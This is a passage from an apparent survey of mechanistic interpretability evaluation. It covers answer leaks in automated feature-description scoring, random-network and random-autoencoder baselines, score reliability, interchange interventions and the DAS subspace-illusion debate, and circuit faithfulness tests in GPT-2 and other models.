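The position of the marks also reveals the answer. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Simulation has a similar problem on these excerpts, because predicting 1 on the middle token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres its excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position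 in non-activating excerpts, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. Detection avoids the problem with marks because it shows the excerpts without them.

OpenAI's original test has a different weakness because it mixes top excerpts with random ones. On 400 of its neurons, GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. Chen compared this with a prediction that gives every token in an excerpt the same value, the excerpt's true average activation, which scored 0.288. Nobody could make this prediction without already knowing the activations, but it shows how high a prediction can score just by distinguishing strongly activating excerpts from the rest. A description that names the topic of the top excerpts deserves some credit for helping to do this, but the correlation doesn't show whether the description also picks out the right tokens.

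### Whether scorers use the leaks

The marks reveal the answer, but a language model may not use them. Chen tested this by rebuilding the fuzzing items so that non-activating excerpts had the same patterns of marks as activating ones. The scores of the rules based on marks fell to about 0.5, as they should. Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been counting marks.

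The evidence on the other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is less reassuring. Gemini accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate dropped by only about 4 points on the same items, which suggests that Gemini's drop was not just due to those excerpts being harder for other reasons. Chen could not rerun Gemini on the rebuilt items because Google had retired the model.

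Scorers trained on stored excerpts are at greater risk of scoring well without using the descriptions. Chen trained a small model to predict, from a feature's description, which tokens in the excerpts activate the feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

### A condition for counting a score as evidence

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if two inequalities hold:

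score with the real description > best score without a description

score with a shuffled description ≤ best score without a description

The right-hand side is the best result from a set of simple rules chosen in advance. These rules may use a token's position, the marks, and which excerpt the token belongs to, but not the description or the excerpt's words. A shuffled description is one from a different feature.

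Shuffling the descriptions is necessary because a scorer also reads the excerpts. A simulator might predict high activations on unusual nouns, whatever the description says, and beat every rule based on layout. It would do just as well with shuffled descriptions, which would show that its score didn't depend on what they said.

The language models on Neuronpedia do not satisfy the first inequality. To see whether any scorer could, Chen built new items for 49 features from 64-token excerpts of ordinary web text. For each feature, five excerpts contained an activation, at any position, and five were random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

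Jev's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it was given the real descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. Predicting the middle token gave 0.003. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain information about when the features fire. It is less clear that Jev does better than predicting each excerpt's true average, which scored 0.166, because the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

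Jev's score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on excerpts without the clues. To test whether the missing clues caused the fall, Chen varied the length and centring of the excerpts separately. Shorter excerpts raised the score by 0.084, while centring made almost no difference. Scores from excerpts of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, even without any leak.

Chen concludes that the absolute score on leaky items is weak evidence about the description, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the two kinds of item, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen could also rescore one published comparison, in which a larger autoencoder had beaten a smaller one by 0.03 on fuzzing. Removing the clues changed the gap by only 0.004. But the test for damaged rankings is weak. When Chen planted a positional clue in half the features,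 the test failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

### Removing the trained model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

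*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the story to describe a similar failure in AI research, in which a method's explanation describes something the system is known not to contain. An early example involves saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that such maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

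Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
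- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared.

A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test. In the largest of these models, features from the trained and randomised networks got similar scores at every layer tested. Only the version with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. In the smallest models, features from the trained network scored higher. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random networks in a single-layer model in 2023.

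The low score for inconsistent embeddings is some evidence that the scorer wasn't getting its answers from the layout of the marks. If it had been, it should have done well on that version too.

### What a random network can contain

The result sounds as if the descriptions must be fictions, but Heap and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. A random network still receives real text, and if its embeddings are consistent, it receives the same numbers each time a word appears. Some of that structure can survive the random layers. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions,

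x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

with most of the strengths z equal to zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed while the strengths have stayed the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with such steps preserve this kind of structure and may strengthen it, but they do not establish which effect explains their main result.

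The features they found in random networks mostly fit this account. One fired on "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Another, in an untrained network, fired on "trainers" whether the text was about a tennis club, medical training equipment or running shoes. A description that names the word would predict these features well and deserve its high score, but the score would not show that the network had learned the concept.

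Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over distinct tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, while in random networks it stayed low. Features in random networks that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor scores, but some features in trained networks responded to many tokens and still scored well. Researchers most hope to find features of this kind, and an average score does not distinguish them from single-word features.

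How much a random network preserves also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on models trained on chess games, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest language is unusual because many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

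### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions started at random values and could move only within a limited angle.

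They then had a language model describe 200 features from each autoencoder and predict which of 100 excerpts activated each one. In their main comparison, accuracy was 0.87 for the restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. They found similarly small gaps when they used single features to classify texts by topic or sentiment, and when they edited facts by changing features.

The closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This allows a direction of the form

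0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (anything perpendicular to it)

The main experiments used activations with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training could give a feature a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction. Training could also adjust the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is what the description has to predict.

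The stricter versions did worse. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. At a comparable setting, the two fully fixed versions accounted for about 60% of the variance in the activations, while the soft-frozen version reached 79% and full training 85%. The experiment shows that autoencoders can score well without moving far from a random start, but it doesn't show that random features score as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. They suggest that a new autoencoder design should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin.

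### Explanations as statistical estimates

A random network gives a better baseline than guessing, but one random network could score unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using many of them and treating each explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to a collection of random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

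If none of the 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.10.

The paper does this with probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Researchers often take a probe's success as evidence that the network represents the property. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT, although their advantage grew in later layers. In identifying parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

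Parts of speech are easy to predict from a random network because the word itself gives most of the answer. A probe that beats guessing may therefore have found information already in the input. The trained network's contribution is the difference between the probe's score on it and its score on the random copies.

Different baselines can help separate what the trained layers contribute from what the embeddings already contain. One experiment trained probes on Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the text had passed through randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the final layers their advantage over the randomised layers was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do add geographical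 information, but much of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also learned during training, so randomising them too would have tested the effect of training the whole model rather than the layers alone.

Under the paper's broader proposal, researchers would state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report how uncertain the estimate is and which alternatives they tested. One objection is that the failures come from particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper's reply is that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are already statistical remedies, introduced one at a time.

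The paper itself calls beating a random network a low bar. An explanation can beat one and still be wrong, and with enough data even a trivial advantage becomes statistically significant, so the size of the advantage is more informative than the p-value. The paper also exempts exploratory research, which aims to generate hypotheses.

### Repeating the scoring

Even a score that beats its baselines is of little use if it changes every time someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

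ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the procedure. If features differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.1, but each feature's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The paper follows the convention that values of at least 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor.

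They studied features from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. For a new draw, they gave the explainer a new random sample of ten from the 100 excerpts that activated a feature most strongly. They also compared four collections of text, two explainer models and three paraphrases of each description. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

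| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The slightly negative values can occur because researchers estimate the variances from a limited sample, and in practice they mean no reliability. Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on the wording of a description, as one would hope, but they depend heavily on which excerpts the explainer happened to see. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even when only the wording changes.

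Some disagreement between corpora is legitimate, because a feature may have a clear meaning in web pages and hardly fire in computer code. But the researchers found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. In simulation, the ten best features on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than expected by chance. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed the problem, because they stayed similar across conditions even when the scores changed.

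The researchers also compared these effects with differences between three SAE architectures. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of excerpts alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Which architecture scored better also depended on the test. The largest difference on Pythia, between two designs on simulation, almost disappeared on fuzzing. These percentages are approximate and come from one scorer model and one layer of each network.

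Average scores can still be useful for comparing autoencoders when the ICC is low. The ICC measures how well a test distinguishes individual features, so it would also be low if all features were described about equally well. Random variation between draws largely cancels out in an average. If each feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 250 features has a standard deviation of about 0.2 / √250, or 0.013. Changing the corpus is a more serious problem because it can shift all the scores together. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. Two papers that use different text could therefore report quite different averages for the same autoencoder.

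Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before interpreting any difference, and reporting the corpus, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. These steps would not replace the tests without descriptions. Chen points out that a test can be perfectly repeatable and still leak its answers, because a clue that is present in every repetition adds no variation.

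### The BERT illusion

Changing the corpus can change what a component appears to mean, as well as its score. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. In Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking an object from a pocket or briefcase. Each pattern was clear enough that a researcher with only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt it.

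The researchers then had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Two people examined each set.

| Source of the sentences | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Random sentences rarely produced such patterns, so the patterns were not purely imagined. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

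Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, which usually have something in common. In another collection, the furthest sentences belong to a different cluster. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

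The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets, and their own data suggest that some would pass. They sorted the sentences in each of four datasets into five bands by a neuron's activation, then checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four, which would almost never happen if the bands were in random order.

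## Predicting what happens when a component is changed

A description can predict a component's activation better than every baseline and still leave open whether the model uses the component. Suppose the next matrix's output depends only on the difference between two neurons' activations, while the year in the prompt affects only their sum. A test on the activations would detect the year, but the year could not affect the model's output through that matrix. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that in GPT-2 small, the matrix at the end of each MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions of change in those activations therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

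Observing more activations can't settle which directions matter, so researchers have to intervene.

### Interchange interventions

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, the kind of patch described earlier for the year neuron. The model completes a base prompt, such as "The year after 2023 is", while the neuron is set to the value it had on a source prompt about a different year. If the description is correct, the model should answer with the year after the source year.

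One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the experiment on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the output matches the prediction. Here are five invented results:

| Base year | Source year | Predicted answer | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2000 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 2010 | 2002 | 2003 | 2003 |
| 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2002 |
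| 2001 | 2003 | 2004 | 2002 |
| 2003 | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 |

Three of the five match, so the IIA is 60%. In the fourth row the patch had no effect, and in the fifth it produced an answer that fits neither prompt. All the source years lie between 2000 and 2003 because the neuron should be inactive on other years, and an inactive neuron carries no information about which year the model should use.

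The choice of pairs affects the score. If the researcher added five pairs with the same year in both prompts, the IIA would rise to 80%, even though a neuron with no effect would pass those pairs too. The model also has to answer the unpatched prompts correctly, or its mistakes will count against the description.

IIA does not detect changes too small to alter the answer. Some researchers therefore measure how much the patch changes the difference between the log probabilities of two answers. But this difference can change by a large fraction while the answer stays the same. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patch that lowers the probability of the more likely answer from 0.505 to 0.5025. With only two possible answers, that halves the difference in log probabilities, but the model still gives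 the same answer.

### Patching the neurons that descriptions pick out

Huang and colleagues used IIA for the second half of their audit of OpenAI's descriptions. They grouped neurons in GPT-2 XL by the concept in their descriptions, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The main groups covered about 80,000 neurons. They chose two tasks for each concept, each with 256 pairs of prompts. One location task was to complete sentences like "The capital of Canada is", and one number task was to convert miles into kilometres.

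They then ranked the neurons in three ways and patched the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to all of them. One ranking used the scores of the relevant descriptions. Another used correlation and ranked neurons highest if they fired strongly on the target words and weakly on the other words in the prompts. The third was random.

On most tasks, choosing which neurons to edit by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, and choosing them by correlation worked far better. Only the descriptions of number neurons beat chance, and they still did much worse than correlation.

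The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts. Its success still shows that a small group of neurons mattered, so the lack of such a group can't explain why the descriptions did poorly. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. But 20% of a layer is 1,280 neurons, and in the middle and later layers, patching even a whole layer of neurons had little effect unless the researchers patched several consecutive layers together.

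### From one neuron to a hypothesis about the algorithm

In the year test, the predicted answer is always the source prompt's own answer, so a researcher could score 100% without explaining anything, by copying the model's entire final state from the source run. In a better test, the researcher predicts an answer that neither prompt would normally produce.

Causal abstraction, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, predicts how changing a component will affect the model's output. The researcher writes a small program that might describe how the model does the task, and claims that certain parts of the model correspond to the program's variables. To test the claim, the researcher changes a variable in the program, makes the corresponding patch in the model, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the rate of agreement. According to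 Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% makes the program a faithful explanation of the model's behaviour under the interventions performed, and lower scores justify less confidence in using the program as a stand-in for the model.

A common example uses sentences that GPT-2 small usually completes correctly, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". One candidate program determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then outputs the other name. The repeated name, John, comes second in this sentence but first in a source sentence that begins "When John and Mary went to the shop" and continues in the same way. Setting the program's position variable to "first" while it processes the original sentence makes it output the second name, "John". The correct answer to both sentences is "Mary", so if the patched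 model answers "John", the patch has probably transferred the position of the repeated name and not the source's answer.

The researcher still has to find the part of the model that corresponds to the variable. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in activation space. For a direction v of length 1, the patched state is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

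This copies the source's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was. DAS starts from a random v and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusts v by gradient descent until the patched model gives the program's answers as often as possible.

Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for the name's position in GPT-2 small. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an IIA of about 70%. No direction in any one of that layer's attention heads scored above zero. The two heads identified by earlier research scored below 20% together, and the score kept rising as the others were added. Like the results on single neurons, this suggests that small, convenient parts are often the wrong units.

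### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for a direction whose patch has the right effect, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction need not be one the model uses. They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the number to the output.

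With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values and leaves out the third. The states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v had carried the number. But the patch produced this output by using the difference in the first value to make the second nonzero, which activates a pathway that is dormant in every normal run.

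The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for the name's position in the MLP activations of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier research had found the layer 8 MLP to be unimportant for the task. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the average preference is gone, a larger one means the model tends to prefer the other name, and a negative one means the patch strengthened the original preference.

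| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that the next matrix maps to zero. No part of the residual-stream direction is strictly disconnected, because so many later components read from the residual stream, so the researchers instead removed the part that the three most relevant attention heads cannot read. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which has no effect by itself, while the residual-stream direction's effect hardly depended on the part they removed.

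The MLP result might instead mean that the layer contains two directions that both carry the name's position but normally cancel out, so that patching one of them upsets the balance. In the tiny network, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −4, which cancels the +4 from v. Makelov and colleagues think GPT-2 is unlikely to work this way. They could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer has learned. They also argue that nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

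### The reply

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions are part of how the network represents information, and that a good method should find them. Their main technical objection is that the check for illusions also classifies good directions as illusions. In the tiny network, for example, the third hidden value is clearly the correct direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

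That calculation assumes the shortened vector keeps its new length. The original experiments rescaled it to length 1, which removes the problem here because patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but expect it to make the problem worse. The illusory direction also becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 once its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled, so it passes the check too. The check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network because only one direction affects the output. In GPT-2, the matrix's output depends on 768 directions, so the check has more chance of telling them apart.

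In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. Neither side's metric resolves the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how large an effect one component should have.

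The objection is stronger for Makelov and colleagues' second set of experiments, which was on facts. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained on one pair can learn to produce the source's answer, the same loophole as in the year test. The experiments on names don't have this flaw, since the test sentences used new names, objects and wording.

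Geiger signed the reply and also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The two groups disagree less in practice than their argument over the word suggests. Both accept that DAS can find useful directions and that a successful patch needs further checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a given position must pass through, and tracing which components write to the direction and read from it.

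### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the larger effect comes mostly from how the direction was trained. Such results are common, and researchers have often taken them instead as a sign that the method had isolated the concept more cleanly.

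Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w describe how sensitive the output is to each part of the state. If the changes are small enough for the network to behave roughly linearly, patching along v changes the output by

(w·v)(v·Δ)

and patching the whole state changes it by w·Δ. Adding up the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions gives the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others pull the output back.

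The tiny network is exactly linear, so it shows this without any approximation. Its three perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) have effects of 4, −4 and 4, and the whole state has an effect of 4. Other directions do more. The largest possible effect is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

which is about 8.3 here, at a direction halfway between w and Δ. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will move towards that direction, even though the network itself never produces such an effect.

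Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. Directions trained there with the usual DAS objective typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. Directions trained from the same random starting points to match the true effect typically came within 3% of it. Inside six smaller models, directions trained with the usual objective had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer.

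In one of their examples, the model reads the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and then has to judge the film. At layer 10 of a small Qwen model, copying the whole state at the verb moved the judgement about a tenth as far as changing the review did. Patching along the learned direction moved it 86% as far, but this fell to 9% when the researchers kept all later attention patterns as they were in the unpatched run. The patch had worked mostly by making the last word attend more to the verb, which copying the whole state hardly did.

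The problem also affects rankings of methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Simple alternatives, such as taking the difference between the average states for singular and plural subjects, came close to copying the whole state once Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected an error in the benchmark's code. CausalGym also subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS was no better than copying the whole state in seven of the nine model sizes. Much of DAS's lead on the main ranking therefore comes from its freedom to fit the output.

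They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state beside every learned effect, and treating any amount above the whole state's effect as a product of the method. This would catch exaggerated effects, but it can't show that a direction is the right one. The illusory direction in the tiny network would pass, because its effect is 4, the same as the whole state's. An effect larger than the whole state's doesn't prove a direction wrong either, since the residual direction for the name's position has such an effect and did well on the other checks.

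DAS allows only straight directions. If researchers allow any transformation of the activations, however complicated, almost any program can pass the test.

### States that never occur

A patched state combines parts of two runs, and no prompt may produce that combination. Suppose the states for some class of input all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. If one state is at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural set unless that set fills a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produce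 unnatural states. Other experiments deliberately go further, and some multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15.

An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if it differs only in ways that later layers ignore. Otherwise it can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that distinguishes class A from class B using four numbers:

- Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0).
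- Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1).

One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero on all four natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network then outputs A, but only because of a unit that is never active on real examples of A. If the researcher moves the patched state back among the natural A states, the network stops outputting A.

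The damage may also stay hidden. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others where C would never normally appear. Researchers who tested only the first kind of context would conclude that the patch had worked. Checking every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues suggest that researchers report how much their patched states differ from natural ones and test each intervention in several contexts.

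They also tried to reduce the drift by training DAS to keep each patched state close to the average of natural states with the same values of the program's variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the drift without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, ordinary DAS and the modified version both had an IIA above 99%, but the modified version reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training. The two solutions therefore differed in ways that their high IIA did not show. Reducing the drift makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

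### Predicting what the model will write

The tests described so far need a task with a known right answer. Many descriptions have no such task, especially those of features that push the model towards a topic or style. Researchers can test these descriptions by amplifying the feature while the model writes and checking whether the text fits the description. Changing a model's output in this way is called steering.

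*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* turns this into a number called the intervention score. The model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature changed. A second language model reads each continuation, and the score measures how much likelier the description becomes:

score = average of [log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | normal text)]

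If the second model gives the description a probability of 0.001 after reading the normal text and 0.004 after reading the changed text, that pair contributes ln 4, or about 1.4.

Changing a feature strongly enough can make a model repeat one word forever, which is very easy to describe. The paper therefore compares features only at equal strength, measured by how far the change shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than those from a random one, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Both comparisons matter because random networks and autoencoders can do well on activation tests.

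Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The reputation feature mentioned earlier, for example, scores only 0.6 on detection. A low activation score may therefore mean that the description focuses on the feature's inputs, and that a description based on its outputs would do better.

Steering also tests whether a feature's description is useful in practice, and for this purpose it should be compared with the simplest method that does the same job. For example, a user who wants a model to write about reputation can ask it to. If steering with the feature is less reliable than a plain instruction, the description may still be accurate, but successful steering is weak evidence that it is useful.

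Successful steering also does not show that the model normally uses the component in the same way. The clearest case comes from editing facts. A small change to the weights of one MLP layer can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this does not show that the layer stored the fact. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that did not seem to store the fact, and Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the edit does nearly the same thing as a change along a single direction, and it fails almost completely without that direction's disconnected part. The edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer ever held the fact.

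## Testing whole circuits

Claiming that a circuit carries out a behaviour implies that the rest of the model isn't needed for that behaviour. Researchers usually test this by ablating the rest and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied example is the sentence about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts that John hands the drink to Mary. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice. A second group moves this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to the repeated name. Those later heads, called name movers, then copy the remaining name to the output. Including several supporting groups, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

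The score F is the log probability of the correct name minus the log probability of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the full model it is 3.56, so the correct name is typically about 35 times as probable. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name is repeated.

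Faithfulness in this study is the gap between the full model M and the circuit C:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's score. This figure is for the circuit's attention heads together with all the MLPs, because the researchers left every MLP running throughout. GPT-2 can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are removed.

### Backup parts and unnecessary parts

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little on this task had taken over their role. A circuit that omits these backup heads can be perfectly faithful and still lead to wrong predictions about what the model would do if the name movers were ablated.

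Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch this. For any set of heads K within the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way, so the following gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only the first route is faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still reaches the answer through the second route.

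The researchers couldn't try every K, so they sampled. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when they built K head by head to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

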